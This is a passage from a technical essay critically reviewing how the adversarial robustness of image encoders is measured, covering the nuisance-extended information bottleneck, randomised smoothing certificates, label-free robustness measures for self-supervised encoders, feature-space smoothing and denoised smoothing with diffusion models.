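This search is infeasible, because it covers all possible pictures and its constraint is hard to compute. They approximate it with a nuisance code zₙ, which holds whatever the main code leaves out. Jeong and colleagues explain the idea in their conference slides: the two codes together must be able to reconstruct the picture, but the nuisance code must contain nothing about the label. Everything related to the label then has to go into z. In symbols, the encoder maximises

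$$I(z;y)-\beta I(x;z)-I(z_n;y)+\alpha I(x;z,z_n).$$

For a picture of a ship, the main code should hold the hull, the mast and the water, and the nuisance code should hold details such as the exact shade of the sky.

A lemma in the paper is meant to show why this protects the code. It assumes that the altered picture still contains all the information about the label, and that its codes meet three conditions:

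- Together they determine the altered picture completely.
- The nuisance code is independent of the label.
- The two codes are independent of each other.

According to the lemma, the main code keeps all the information about the label, but the lemma's three conditions are not quite sufficient for this. Suppose a picture consists of two random bits, and its label is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If each code holds one bit, all three conditions are met, but the main code alone reveals nothing about the label. The conclusion follows if the nuisance code is independent of the label and the main code taken jointly.

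Even the repaired lemma would not guarantee correct predictions. If an alteration gave every cat the code of a dog and every dog the code of a cat, the codes would contain as much information as before, but a probe trained on the original codes would misclassify all of these pictures. The lemma's conditions must also hold for the altered pictures, which the encoder is not trained on. The lemma therefore gives a reason to expect more stable features, but experiments are needed to determine whether they are robust.

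Jeong and colleagues train three other networks alongside the encoder. A decoder reconstructs the picture from both codes. A classifier learns to predict the label from the nuisance code, while the encoder learns to prevent this. A third network learns to distinguish the codes from independent normal noise. The paper calls the training against the last two networks adversarial, but those networks receive only codes, and the training doesn't include a search for altered pictures that cause mistakes.

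A ResNet-18 trained with all of these parts had an average error of 23.3% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Removing the reconstruction loss alone raised the error to 29.2%, and removing only the loss that hides the label from the nuisance code raised it to 24.1%. Removing only the independence loss lowered the error to 22.4%, although independence is one of the lemma's conditions.

### What the certified scores measured

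For the certified comparison, Jeong and colleagues trained ViT-S, a small vision transformer, on CIFAR-10. They used several common augmentations, such as blending two pictures or pasting part of one into another, because transformers otherwise overfit this dataset. They then smoothed each trained network with σ = 0.1 and certified it using the procedure of Cohen and colleagues.

At radius 0.1, which equals the noise level σ, the smoothing formula certifies a correct prediction only if the network gives the right label to at least about 84% of a picture's noisy copies. The NIB network met this threshold for 56.8% of the test pictures, and the VIB network did so for 39.6%. NIB also had the highest certified accuracy at every other radius tested.

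A gap of 17.2 points would be far too large to come from the choice of images, even if each score used only 500 of them. Variation between training runs is a greater concern, because Jeong and colleagues report no spread across random seeds for this result, and Korshunova and colleagues found that seeds mattered a great deal for a similar bottleneck.

The radius is also very small, covering an ℓ∞ change of about 0.46/255, less than half a brightness level. With 100,000 votes, σ = 0.1 cannot certify a radius above about 0.38, so all three networks would score 0% at the common ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

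Jeong and colleagues call the result "free adversarial robustness". It is free in that training involves no attacks, but the majority vote still requires running the network many times.

### The case for a common yardstick

An earlier workshop version of the work explains the choice of certificates. Jeong, Yu and colleagues, in *Learning Robust Representations via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck*, point out that attacks usually leave very little accuracy unless a network has had thorough adversarial training. They consider smoothing a more meaningful measure, even for the cross-entropy baseline. The full argument for the protocol has four steps:

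1. Every network goes through the same procedure, with the same noise, number of votes and confidence level.
2. The procedure uses only predicted labels, so nobody has to adapt an attack to each architecture, and masked gradients cannot affect the score.
3. Ordinary networks get scores above zero, so the measure can tell them apart.
4. Each score is a proven lower bound, which no later attack can overturn.

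A fair comparison of bottleneck methods by attack would need an adaptive attack for each method, and a certificate avoids that work. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) uses four checks for masked gradients to support the attack scores of one such method, but two of the four both test whether accuracy is higher under a single-step attack than under 20 steps of PGD. Popovic and colleagues found that Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds learned noise inside a network, passed all five of the usual checks even though its apparent robustness came mainly from masked gradients.

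Mangal and colleagues make the most general case for the fourth step. Attack accuracy depends on which attacks exist on the day of the test, so every new defence invites a stronger attack, and the cycle continues. They argue that certification ends this cycle for adversaries with a fixed budget, and they prove what a certified score implies about new pictures. Suppose that natural pictures with different true labels are always at least 2ε apart, and that no change within ε alters a picture's true label. Then, for a classifier F and any way an adversary might alter pictures drawn from a distribution D,

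$$\text{certified accuracy of }F\text{ on }D\ \le\ \text{accuracy of }F\text{ on the altered pictures}.$$

The theorem holds because the adversary's change doesn't alter the true label and a certified picture keeps its correct prediction under every allowed change, so the prediction is still correct after the attack. The theorem concerns the whole distribution, but the score measured on a test set of 10,000 pictures is within about two percentage points of the true one at 99.9% confidence.

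However, Mangal and colleagues do not fully endorse how Jeong and colleagues use certificates. They think certification is useful mainly when training has prepared the network for it. Their theorem also applies to each model separately, so a higher certified score does not prove that one model is more robust than another.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that practitioners have no clear criteria for evaluating certification schemes, and that calling robustness "guaranteed" can give users false expectations. The NIB result could easily do this, because a reader who sees "56.8% certified" may not realise that the guarantee applies to a vote and to changes of less than half a brightness level per pixel value.

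The third step of the argument also needs a qualification. Attacks reduce the accuracy of ordinary networks to zero at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but the certificates here only cover changes up to about one-seventeenth the length of the largest change that budget allows. Attacks this small might leave ordinary networks with considerable accuracy, and so give them different scores too. Korshunova and colleagues suspected that their bottleneck networks were robust only to much smaller changes than the standard budget allows. Jeong and colleagues could have checked whether the certificates were needed to get scores above zero by attacking all three networks at radius 0.1.

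### A higher lower bound on a less robust model

Certificates can rank models in the wrong order, as two hypothetical models illustrate. Both are smoothed with σ = 0.1 and tested on 100 images at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures the vote gets right | 60 | 80 |
| Share of right votes on each of them | 90% | 80% |
| Certified radius | 0.128 | 0.084 |
| Certified accuracy at 0.1 | 60% | 0% |
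| Worst-case accuracy at 0.1 | 60% | 80% |

Model A has certificates for all 60 pictures that it gets right. It gets the other 40 wrong even without an attack, so its worst-case accuracy is exactly 60%.

Model B's base classifier gives the wrong label whenever noise moves a picture by more than 0.128 either way along one direction in pixel space, which happens to 20% of the noisy copies. If an adversary moves the picture by 0.1 in that direction, it gets closer to the mistakes on one side but further from those on the other, so the right label still wins 60% of the votes. Changes in other directions do less harm. The certificate is computed from the vote share alone, so it must allow for the case where all the mistakes lie on one side and the same change would leave the right label with only 44% of the votes. Model B therefore gets no certificates at this radius, although no adversary can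 defeat it there on any of the 80 pictures.

Real networks are unlikely to be as extreme as Model B, but the amount by which a certificate underestimates robustness still depends on where a network's mistakes lie. Nothing ensures that this amount is similar for two networks with different training objectives. New attacks cannot invalidate either score, by the fourth step of the argument, but a later certifier that used more information than the vote share could raise the two scores by different amounts and reverse their order.

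NIB's score of 56.8% would prove the ranking if it exceeded an upper bound on the smoothed VIB network's worst-case accuracy. That bound could be the smoothed network's accuracy on unaltered pictures, which needs no attack, or its accuracy under an attack at radius 0.1. Either comparison would rank only the smoothed networks, which classify by majority vote, and not the same networks without smoothing.

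### Robust features or tolerance of noise?

A higher certified score at the same σ means only that a network classified copies of the inputs with random noise added correctly more consistently. The network may rely on features that are stable in general, or it may only tolerate the kind of noise used in the test.

Other experiments by Jeong and colleagues give some evidence on this. The researchers tested the same kinds of network on CIFAR-10-C, a set of images with 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and compression, each at five levels of severity.

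| Training objective | Error on clean pictures | Average error on corrupted pictures | Error at the highest severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 6.08% | 16.0% | 26.5% |
| VIB | 5.98% | 15.2% | 24.9% |
| NIB | 4.97% | 12.3% | 19.5% |

NIB's error under Gaussian noise, the kind that smoothing uses, was 17.8%. Jeong and colleagues also plotted Gaussian error against clean error for networks with various augmentations and settings, and NIB networks made fewer mistakes under noise than cross-entropy networks with similar clean accuracy. They give no Gaussian figure for VIB, so we can't tell how much of the 17.2-point gap in certified accuracy goes along with a gap in accuracy under Gaussian noise. The comparison with cross-entropy suggests that a large part of it could.

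One design choice also favoured noise tolerance. For vision transformers, Jeong and colleagues replaced the usual squared-error reconstruction loss with one based on structural similarity, which compares the brightness and local structure of two pictures. This lowered NIB's error under Gaussian noise from 20.0% to 17.8%, but raised it under glass-like blur from 18.3% to 19.7% and under pixelation from 13.4% to 14.3%. A score based on Gaussian noise captures the improvement but not the losses. The average error over all corruptions still fell from 13.0% to 12.3%, so the choice was reasonable for their purposes.

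Exposure to noise during training can matter more than the choice of objective. Cohen and colleagues' noise-trained network, which had no bottleneck, certified 60% of CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25 with σ = 0.12. This is higher than NIB's score, even though the radius is two and a half times as large, but the architectures differ. A baseline trained on noisy images would therefore have an unfair advantage.

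Defenders of the protocol have a good answer here, because none of the standard augmentations that Jeong and colleagues list is Gaussian noise on the pixels. VIB and NIB both add noise to their codes during training, unlike cross-entropy. This may give them an advantage over cross-entropy, but it cannot explain why NIB beats VIB.

In the workshop version, Jeong and colleagues also adapted every network's batch normalisation layers on noisy images for ten passes through the training set before certification. At radius 0.25, which requires more than 99% of the votes, certified accuracy was 47.2% for a baseline and 51.4% for the nuisance method, so the advantage doesn't come only from the baseline's lack of exposure to noise. The gap of 4.2 points is much smaller than 17.2, but the two aren't directly comparable because the radii differ and the architectures probably do too. The adaptation changed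 only the normalisation layers, so a baseline trained fully on noise might have closed the gap.

NIB also improved results on tests without added noise. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set, NIB's error was 11.6% and VIB's was 13.6%. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes, NIB lowered ViT-S's error from 70.3% to 67.1%. When Jeong and colleagues gave objects random new backgrounds, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 80.5%. These results make it more likely that NIB's features are stable in general, not only under noise. They are weaker evidence about worst-case changes, because robustness to those can conflict with robustness to ordinary ones. Jeong and colleagues cite findings that adversarial training often makes networks worse at handling ordinary corruptions.

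At σ = 0.1, NIB has the strongest guarantee of the smoothed classifiers compared, and its noise tolerance is a legitimate part of that result because the proof requires consistent labels under noise. Noise tolerance does confound a comparison of representations, since the score depends on the encoder, the layers that read its code and the noise both were trained on. To separate these factors, an evaluator could train every network on the same noise and then certify them all at several values of σ. If NIB kept its lead throughout, exposure to noise in training would be an unlikely explanation.

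## Self-supervised encoders: scoring features before there is a task

Jeong and colleagues trained each of their encoders together with a CIFAR-10 classifier, so they had labels to certify. Developers release many encoders without a classifier. Self-supervised learning trains an encoder on unlabelled pictures, for example to give similar features to two altered copies of the same picture. Contrastive methods also push the features of different pictures apart. The encoder has no worst-case accuracy to bound until other people download it and train a probe for their own task.

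An evaluator can train a probe on a labelled task and attack the resulting classifier, or attack the features directly by searching for the allowed change to the picture that moves them furthest. These two attacks can give very different results. A probe that tells cats from dogs ignores most directions in feature space, so the features can move a long way without changing the predicted label, but a much smaller move across the probe's boundary changes it. A feature attack therefore bounds a probe's worst-case accuracy only if the evaluator runs that probe on the altered pictures, and the bound is usually looser than one from attacking the probe directly.

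The result also depends on how the evaluator measures distance. Multiplying an encoder's features by ten makes every distance between them ten times larger, but a linear probe with weights a tenth as large makes the same decisions. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, avoids this problem by ignoring their lengths, but a probe may use those lengths.

### Measures without labels

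Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, aimed to score encoders without choosing a task. Their attacker has a public encoder but not the private classifier built on it. The attacker alters a picture of a cat until its features resemble those of a dog, and hopes the classifier will mistake it for a dog. They ran these attacks using PGD, with a distance between features in place of the classification loss. An untargeted attack pushes a picture's features away from their original position, and a targeted one pulls them towards another picture's features.

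They compared distances within each encoder, so that the scale of its features would not matter:

- The universal quantile is the share of random pairs of pictures whose features are no further apart than the attack moved the features of one picture.
- Breakaway risk is the probability that an attacked picture's features end up closer to those of a random other picture than to their own original position.
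- Nearest-neighbour accuracy is the share of attacked pictures whose closest unaltered picture is still their own original.
- Overlap risk is the probability that, when two pictures are each altered to resemble the other, the impostor ends up closer to the first picture's features than the altered first picture does.

The tests covered six self-supervised encoders and a supervised one, all based on ResNet-50. No self-supervised encoder came first on every measure. SimCLR had the lowest breakaway risk, at 0.039%, and AMDIM had the highest, at 0.414%. But AMDIM also had the lowest overlap risk, at 34.3%, compared with 91.8% for MoCo v2.

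Some of the differences came from weak attacks. After five steps of an untargeted attack, the median universal quantile was 14% for PixPro and 81% for AMDIM. After 50 steps, it was 99.9% for all seven encoders. Each step changed a pixel value by at most 0.001, so five steps could cover at most a tenth of the ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 (about 13/255). At a budget of 0.10, 50 steps could cover at most half the budget, and the targeted attack was less successful than at 0.05 for every encoder. A larger budget cannot make an encoder more robust, so the attack must have missed better perturbations.

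Nearest-neighbour accuracy had the opposite problem, since 25 attack steps reduced it to 0.1% or less for all seven encoders. Accuracy can be this low even when breakaway risk is tiny. In a collection of a million pictures, a breakaway risk of 0.1% means that about a thousand other pictures are closer to the altered features than the original is.

Because masked gradients can make attacks overestimate robustness, Petrov and Kwiatkowska also used certificates. They trained a linear probe for each encoder on ImageNet images with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.25, then certified 200 test images by randomised smoothing, with 100,000 noisy copies of each. Unlike the attacks, this test uses labels. With only 200 images, a certified accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the test can't separate encoders with similar scores.

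They also tested whether adversarial training without labels would help. They trained MoCo v2, a contrastive encoder, for ten more passes through ImageNet on a mixture of ordinary and attacked pictures. Each of three versions used a different attack: targeted, untargeted, or one that maximised MoCo v2's own training loss.

| Score | MoCo v2 | Three adversarially trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy of a linear probe | 67.4% | 57.2% to 60.2% |
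| Nearest-neighbour accuracy | 0.0% | 17.0% to 64.4% |
| Successful impersonations, 3 attack steps | 34.2% | 15.2% to 18.9% |
| Successful impersonations, 50 attack steps | 76.4% | 71.8% to 76.2% |
| Average certified radius | 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.78 |

An impersonation counts as successful if a cat picture altered to have a dog's features, or the reverse, fools a linear probe that the attacker never used. Adversarial training halved the success rate of the shortest attack but made little difference to the longest. Petrov and Kwiatkowska point out that to fool the adversarially trained encoders, the longest attack had to make more visible changes, which a person might notice.

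The gain in certified accuracy is more secure, since it appeared at every radius. Certified accuracy tripled at a radius of 0.935, but this result applies only to images on which the vote was almost unanimous, because the largest radius that can be certified with σ = 0.25 and 100,000 noisy copies is 0.95.

### Thirty-four attacks on eight encoders

Three years later, *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) made a larger comparison, of seven self-supervised encoders and a supervised one, all ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. It tested them on ImageNet classification, classification on nine smaller datasets, segmentation (labelling every pixel) and object detection. The classification tests used 18 attacks that alter each picture separately and 16 universal attacks, which look for a single change that works on many pictures.

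MoCo v3 had the highest ImageNet accuracy averaged over all 34 attacks, at 40.5%, compared with 34.5% for the supervised network. DINO, SwAV and SimCLR averaged 34.2%, 32.6% and 32.1%, all slightly below the supervised network, although the paper concludes that self-supervised encoders are generally more robust than supervised ones. SimCLR does better than the supervised network only when the score is the share of clean accuracy lost.

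The average is also a poor measure of worst-case accuracy, because an adversary would use the strongest attack available. An attack that changes a single pixel left accuracy between 66% and 73%, while two of the strongest attacks left every encoder below 0.2%. The average therefore mostly reflects accuracy under weak attacks. It also combines attacks with different norms and budgets, so it doesn't correspond to any single worst-case accuracy.

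The scores at one fixed budget are easier to interpret. The smallest ℓ∞ budget for PGD is listed as 0.25, presumably in units of 1/255. After 40 steps at this budget, accuracy was about 42.6% for Barlow Twins, VICReg and MoCo v3, 39.8% for BYOL, 35.4% for the supervised network, and between 25.9% and 26.8% for SimCLR, SwAV and DINO. At four times the budget, no encoder exceeded 1.2% accuracy, but the order was almost the same. A small enough budget can therefore distinguish between encoders that had no adversarial training.

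The order changes when the attack targets features instead of the classifier's output. DINO came last under small-budget PGD but first, with 51.1%, under a universal attack that distorts the network's early features. SimCLR kept only 7.8% under that attack. Another universal attack, which maximises feature distortion without using labels, reduced the supervised network to 9.4%, the lowest of the eight, while MoCo v3 kept 48.6%. Unlike PGD, these attacks apply the same change to many images, so the target may not be the only reason the order changes.

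### Probes, fine-tuning and other tasks

Çağatan and colleagues found that an encoder's ranking by relative loss of accuracy on ImageNet predicts its ranking on other classification tasks, as long as the encoder stays frozen. The rank correlation between this loss and the loss with linear probes on the smaller datasets was 0.93, where 1 means the two orders are identical and around 0 means they are unrelated.

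Many users fine-tune the encoder instead, which means training its weights further on their own task. After fine-tuning, the correlation for attacks on individual pictures fell to 0.12. For universal attacks, it was still 0.88. CIFAR-10 provides an extreme example, under a single-step attack:

| Encoder | Attack accuracy with a linear probe | Attack accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 42.8%, the highest of eight | 62.3%, the lowest |
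| SwAV | 19.4%, the lowest of eight | 79.9%, the highest |

A single-step attack is weak, so some of SwAV's gain may come from gradients that became less useful to the attack after fine-tuning. Even so, a developer who plans to fine-tune has little reason to choose an encoder by how robust it is with a probe.

The ranking doesn't carry over reliably to other tasks either. In segmentation on Pascal VOC, all the networks with frozen encoders lost 73% to 78% of their score, perhaps because the attacks mainly exploited the layers added for segmentation. In person detection, a network built on VICReg lost 84% of its score and one built on Barlow Twins lost 75%, although the two encoders scored almost the same under PGD on ImageNet.

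Architecture also affects how much accuracy an encoder loses under attack. MoCo v3 lost 46% of its accuracy as a ResNet-50 and 61% as a vision transformer of similar size, while DINO lost 55% as a ResNet-50 and 46% as a transformer. Part of DINO's improvement may come from attacks that don't work on transformers, since one family of universal attacks designed for convolutional networks left the transformers within a percentage point of their clean accuracy.

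### Is contrastive pretraining robust by itself?

In *RUSH*, Pang, Liu and Zhou (2022) argue that contrastive pretraining gives an encoder "natural robustness". This training teaches the encoder to give similar features to similar pictures, so they expect the features to change little when an adversary alters a picture slightly. To use this, they pretrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, adding noise to one of the two copies of each picture. They then trained a linear classifier on noisy pictures and classified each picture by a vote over 64 noisy copies.

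The reported clean accuracy without adversarial training was 87.9%. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, accuracy fell to 77.8% under 20-step PGD and 79.5% under AutoAttack.

The alterations are random, though, rather than chosen by an adversary, as in OPL's pretraining. In their own experiments, a SimCLR encoder with an ordinary classifier and without noise or voting scored 0.0% under PGD, so contrastive pretraining alone provided no measurable robustness.

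Contrastive pretraining may still make an encoder better suited to smoothing. When Pang and colleagues added noise only while training the final classifier and during the smoothing vote, accuracy under PGD was 67.8% with a contrastive encoder and 37.6% with a supervised one. Much of this gap comes from clean accuracy, which was 87.2% with the contrastive encoder and 65.4% with the supervised one, but the supervised encoder also lost a larger share of its clean accuracy to the attack.

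RUSH's headline scores are doubtful. AutoAttack was weaker than PGD, and increasing PGD from 20 to 80 steps raised accuracy from 77.5% to 78.3%. The transfer attack is more worrying, as it was for OPL. Adversarial examples built on ACL, an adversarially trained contrastive model, reduced RUSH's accuracy to 62.3%. The paper states that every method it tested did worst against attacks designed for it, but RUSH did worse against these transferred examples. Its worst-case accuracy is therefore at most about 62%, and an attack with better gradients could lower that further.

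Its sensitivity to noise suggests the same thing. With uniform noise of up to 0.7 on each pixel value, accuracy was 85.5% on clean pictures and 85.0% under attack. Either almost no adversarial examples existed within the budget, or the noise prevented the attack from finding them. A certificate doesn't rely on gradients, so it could test whether contrastive encoders suit smoothing. But the theorem of Cohen and colleagues requires Gaussian noise, so someone would have to repeat the comparison with Gaussian noise and certify both encoders.

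### Certificates for the features themselves

A certificate can also apply to an encoder's features before anyone has chosen a task. In 2022, Wang and Liu proposed RVCL, a framework for verifying contrastive encoders without labels. They used extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima, to relate an encoder's certified radius to that of a classifier built on it. Petrov and Kwiatkowska note that RVCL applies only to contrastive models, while their own measures work with any encoder.

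*REaaS* (Qu, Jia and Gong, 2023) considers encoders offered as an online service. A customer sends pictures and receives features, but never sees the encoder. The customer can prove how far the features can move without changing their own classifier's answer, but can't convert that distance into a limit on changes to the picture. REaaS therefore adds a second kind of query, in which the provider takes a picture and a feature distance and returns how much the picture can change with its features guaranteed to stay within that distance. Using the customer's proven distance in this query certifies the encoder and classifier together.

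Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, apply Gaussian smoothing to the features instead of the predicted labels. Let f(x) be an encoder's feature vector for a picture x, scaled to length 1. The smoothed encoder averages the features of noisy copies:

$$\hat f(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[f(x+\eta)\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

The certificate depends on how similar the noisy copies' features are to those of the clean picture. A score S between 0 and 1 measures this:

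$$S(x)=\tfrac12\Big(1+\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[\cos(f(x+\eta),f(x))\big]\Big).$$

For every altered picture x′ within an ℓ2 distance ε of x, the theorem guarantees

$$\cos\big(\hat f(x'),f(x)\big)\ \ge\ 2\,\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(S(x))-\varepsilon/\sigma\big)-1,$$

provided that Φ⁻¹(S(x)) is greater than ε/σ. The guarantee compares the smoothed features of the altered picture with the original encoder's features of the clean one. As with ordinary smoothing, it protects a system only if the system uses the smoothed version.

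The reasoning closely follows ordinary randomised smoothing:

1. Keep the clean features f(x) fixed, and rate any picture by the similarity of its features to them, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.
2. Average this rating over the noisy copies of a picture. For the clean picture, the average is S(x).
3. The half-space argument limits how fast such an average can fall, so at x′ it is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(S(x)) − ε/σ).
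4. Undo the rescaling to get the average similarity between f(x) and the features of the noisy copies of x′.
5. The averaged vector f̂(x′) has length at most 1, so when this average similarity is positive, the cosine between f̂(x′) and f(x) is at least as large.

With σ = 0.5 and an average similarity of 0.8 under noise, S is 0.9. The theorem guarantees a similarity of at least 0.57 for any change of length up to 0.25, and above 0.5 for any change of length up to about 0.30.

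### From similar features to the same label

A similarity of 0.57 has no fixed meaning for a label, because the outcome depends on how close the features are to a boundary. Xia and colleagues work this out for classifiers that compare the features z with one unit vector per label and choose the most similar. Let a_y be the similarity of z to the winning label's vector, a_k its similarity to a competitor's, and ρ the similarity between those two vectors. The label cannot change from y to k if the altered features have a similarity to z above

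$$\gamma_{y,k}=\sqrt{1-\frac{(a_y-a_k)^2}{2(1-\rho)}}.$$

The fraction is the squared distance from z to the boundary between the two labels. The prediction is certified only if the guaranteed similarity exceeds γ for every competing label.

Suppose a_y = 0.8, a_k = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5. Then γ is 0.87, so proving that the features keep a similarity of 0.57 does not guarantee the label. If S were 0.97 instead of 0.9, the prediction would have a certified radius of about 0.19.

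Xia and colleagues tested three encoders trained to match pictures with text: CLIP, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP. They added a module that acts before and after the encoder to reduce the effect of noise, and trained it without changing the encoder's weights. At σ = 0.5, the module raised the average radius for a similarity of 0.5 from 0.10 to 0.46 for CLIP, from 0.13 to 0.51 for SigLIP 2 and from 0.01 to 0.36 for EVA-CLIP. The encoders' ranking stayed the same, but the module accounted for most of each final score.

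On 50 ImageNet classes, converting the feature certificates into label certificates gave nearly the same results as ordinary randomised smoothing. At radius 0.5, certified accuracy with CLIP was 72.6% for the feature method and 73.3% for ordinary smoothing. With SigLIP 2, the figures were 81.3% and 80.9%.

Xia and colleagues explain that label certificates reach further than feature certificates because features can move without crossing a class boundary. But by their formula, this can add at most 0.34 to a picture's radius at σ = 0.5. With CLIP, only 9.2% of pictures had a feature certificate at 0.625, so at most 9.2% should have had a label certificate at 1.0, yet they report 50.0%. This is probably because, for classification, they smoothed the output of an extra layer they had trained on labelled pictures. If so, the ImageNet certificates cover the encoder together with that layer, not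 the encoder's own features.

Their other test matched photographs from the COCO dataset with captions, using the encoders' existing text features instead of training a layer for the task. Without smoothing, CLIP ranked a correct caption first for 56.1% of the photographs, but with smoothing at σ = 0.25, only 10.8% had a certificate at radius 0.25. Many captions have similar meanings, so the boundaries between them lie close to the features.

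The certificates also need a correction for sampling error. Xia and colleagues estimate S from 10,000 noisy copies and describe computing their radius directly from that estimate, although they describe using a lower confidence bound for ordinary smoothing. A probabilistic certificate needs the same kind of bound on S, though with 10,000 copies it would usually reduce the radius only slightly.

Their attacks show that a large change in features need not change the predicted label. On EVA-CLIP with the added module, an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 16 lowered the similarity to 0.5 or below for 99.8% of the pictures, but the classifier still labelled 82.4% correctly. Because the attack maximised the change in features rather than searching for a wrong label, 82.4% is probably a very loose upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

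The same caution applies to the results with LLaVA, a language model that can describe images. Smoothing the image encoder raised captioning accuracy under one feature attack from 1% to 63%. The attack's ℓ∞ budget was 16/255, which allows an ℓ2 change of about 24 on a 224×224 image. The certified radii are all far smaller, so the guarantee does not explain this improvement.

### Rankings of the same encoders by attack and certificate

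Petrov and Kwiatkowska published both kinds of score for the same seven encoders. They report the average certified radius as a percentage and describe it as an average over correctly classified images.

| Encoder | Average certified radius | Successful impersonations, 3 steps | Successful impersonations, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMDIM | 0.68 | 23.2% | 91.0% |
| SimSiam | 0.62 | 21.0% | 80.6% |
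| MoCo v2 | 0.56 | 34.2% | 76.4% |
| MoCo with non-semantic negatives | 0.55 | 48.7% | 85.6% |
| PixPro | 0.54 | 43.0% | 86.7% |
| SimCLR | 0.54 | 40.0% | 88.6% |
| Supervised ResNet-50 | 0.39 | 41.5% | 89.9% |

The rank correlation between certified radius and resistance to impersonation is 0.64 for the shortest attack but only 0.21 for the longest. AMDIM accounts for most of the disagreement. It has the largest certified radius and the second-best resistance to a three-step attack but the worst to a 50-step attack. Without AMDIM, the correlation for the longest attack is 0.94, so with this few encoders, a single one can determine whether the two methods appear to agree.

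Both scores for AMDIM could be correct. The certificate applies to a smoothed classifier with a noise-trained probe on ImageNet, while the impersonation attack fooled an ordinary probe on pictures of cats and dogs. AMDIM's features could be stable under random noise and still easy for an adversary to change.

Adversarial training had similarly mixed results for MoCo v3, which Petrov and Kwiatkowska tested as a vision transformer. It raised the average certified radius from 0.13 to between 0.31 and 0.39, but it also raised the success rate of 50-step impersonation attacks from 90.2% to about 95%. For MoCo v2, both scores improved, though the impersonation success rate fell only slightly.

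Xia and colleagues tested encoders with both an attack and a certificate, each based on the similarity between altered and clean features. EVA-CLIP ranked last on both. SigLIP 2 had a larger average certified radius than CLIP, 0.51 compared with 0.46. Under the stronger attack, with an ℓ2 budget of 4, the similarity stayed above 0.5 for 58.2% of pictures with CLIP but only 45.8% with SigLIP 2. That budget is many times the certified radii, so SigLIP 2 could be more robust to small changes and CLIP to larger ones. The attack could not rank the two at budgets of 0.5 and 1, which are closer to the certified radii, because both scored 100%.

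## Ready-made classifiers certified with a denoiser

Petrov and Kwiatkowska trained a new probe on noisy pictures for each encoder before certifying it. Someone who downloads a finished classifier, or pays to use one online, may be unable to retrain any part of it. Randomised smoothing still applies to such a classifier, but an ordinary network mislabels most noisy copies and so gets almost no certificates. Since 2020, researchers have addressed this by removing the noise before the picture reaches the classifier. This works well, but it makes the score harder to interpret because the certificate covers the denoiser and the classifier together.

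### Near-zero certificates for good features

Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, smoothed an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet without changing it. Its certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 was 4%, compared with 52% for a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images. On CIFAR-10, a smoothed ordinary ResNet-110 classified only about 10% of unaltered images correctly, no better than guessing.

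With noise of σ = 0.5, an ordinary network gets far less than the 84% of correct votes needed to certify a radius equal to σ, however good its features are on clean images. Two ordinary networks can therefore both score close to zero under certification, as they do under attack. Jeong and colleagues avoided this by using much weaker noise.

### A second network to remove the noise

Salman and colleagues put a denoiser D in front of the fixed classifier f and smooth the pair:

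$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \mathbb{P}\big[f(D(x+\eta))=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I).$$

The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, including a denoiser followed by a ready-made classifier. As Salman and colleagues point out, the certificate applies to the resulting smoothed classifier, not to the original one.

Many earlier defences tried to filter out the adversary's change, and attackers broke them by adapting to the filter. This denoiser's task is easier because it only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added and whose distribution is known. The theorem provides the guarantee against the adversary.

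They trained denoisers with two losses. The first is the squared difference between the denoised picture and the original. The second, the stability loss, is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output on the denoised picture and its own label for the original. Computing the stability loss's gradient requires the classifier's weights, so when they treated the classifier as hidden, they used other networks in its place. Training with the stability loss left strange artefacts in a denoised picture of an elephant but led to more certificates than training with the first loss alone.

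At radius 0.5 on ImageNet, the denoiser raised the ResNet-50's certified accuracy from 4% to 33%, or to 31% when the classifier's weights were hidden. Salman and colleagues also certified predictions from four commercial services, run by Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai. To save money, they used only 100 noisy copies of each picture, with σ = 0.25. At the usual confidence level, this limits the certified radius to about 0.38, even if all 100 copies get the same label.

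### One step of a diffusion model

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model that other researchers had already trained to generate pictures. DiffPure also cleans pictures with a diffusion model, but it has no certificate. Carlini and colleagues' procedure does, because it follows the smoothing recipe exactly:

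1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the picture.
2. Find the diffusion timestep t whose noise level matches σ. A diffusion model expects a picture scaled by √α_t plus noise of size √(1 − α_t), so the match is at σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t.
3. Multiply the noisy picture by √α_t and run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean picture.
4. Classify the estimate with an ordinary classifier.
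5. Repeat with fresh noise, count the votes and compute the certified radius as usual.

Diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, twice the usual range, so σ = 0.25, for example, becomes 0.5 on their scale, and the matching α_t is 0.8.

A diffusion model generates a picture in hundreds of small steps, adding a little fresh noise after each. Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers did better after a single large step. The single step gives a blurry but mostly faithful picture, whereas the full process fills in sharp details that may belong to a different object. Using one step also avoids hundreds of runs through the network for every noisy copy.

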